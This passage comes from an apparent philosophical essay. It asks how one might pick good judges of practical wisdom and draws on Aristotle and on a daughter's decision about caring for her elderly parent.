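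That body would still have to decide who is a good judge. If it held a vote, majority opinion would help set the standard that was supposed to be independent of it. If it relied on academic qualifications, it would be assuming that philosophers judge practical matters better than other people. Aristotle asked whom we credit with practical wisdom. This also relies on opinion, but on opinion about people, and neighbours who disagree about what the daughter should do may still agree about whose advice is worth having. For her case they might suggest a district nurse, a woman who regrets giving up her job to look after her mother, a man who regrets keeping his, and an eighty-one-year-old who tells his own children that he is fine.
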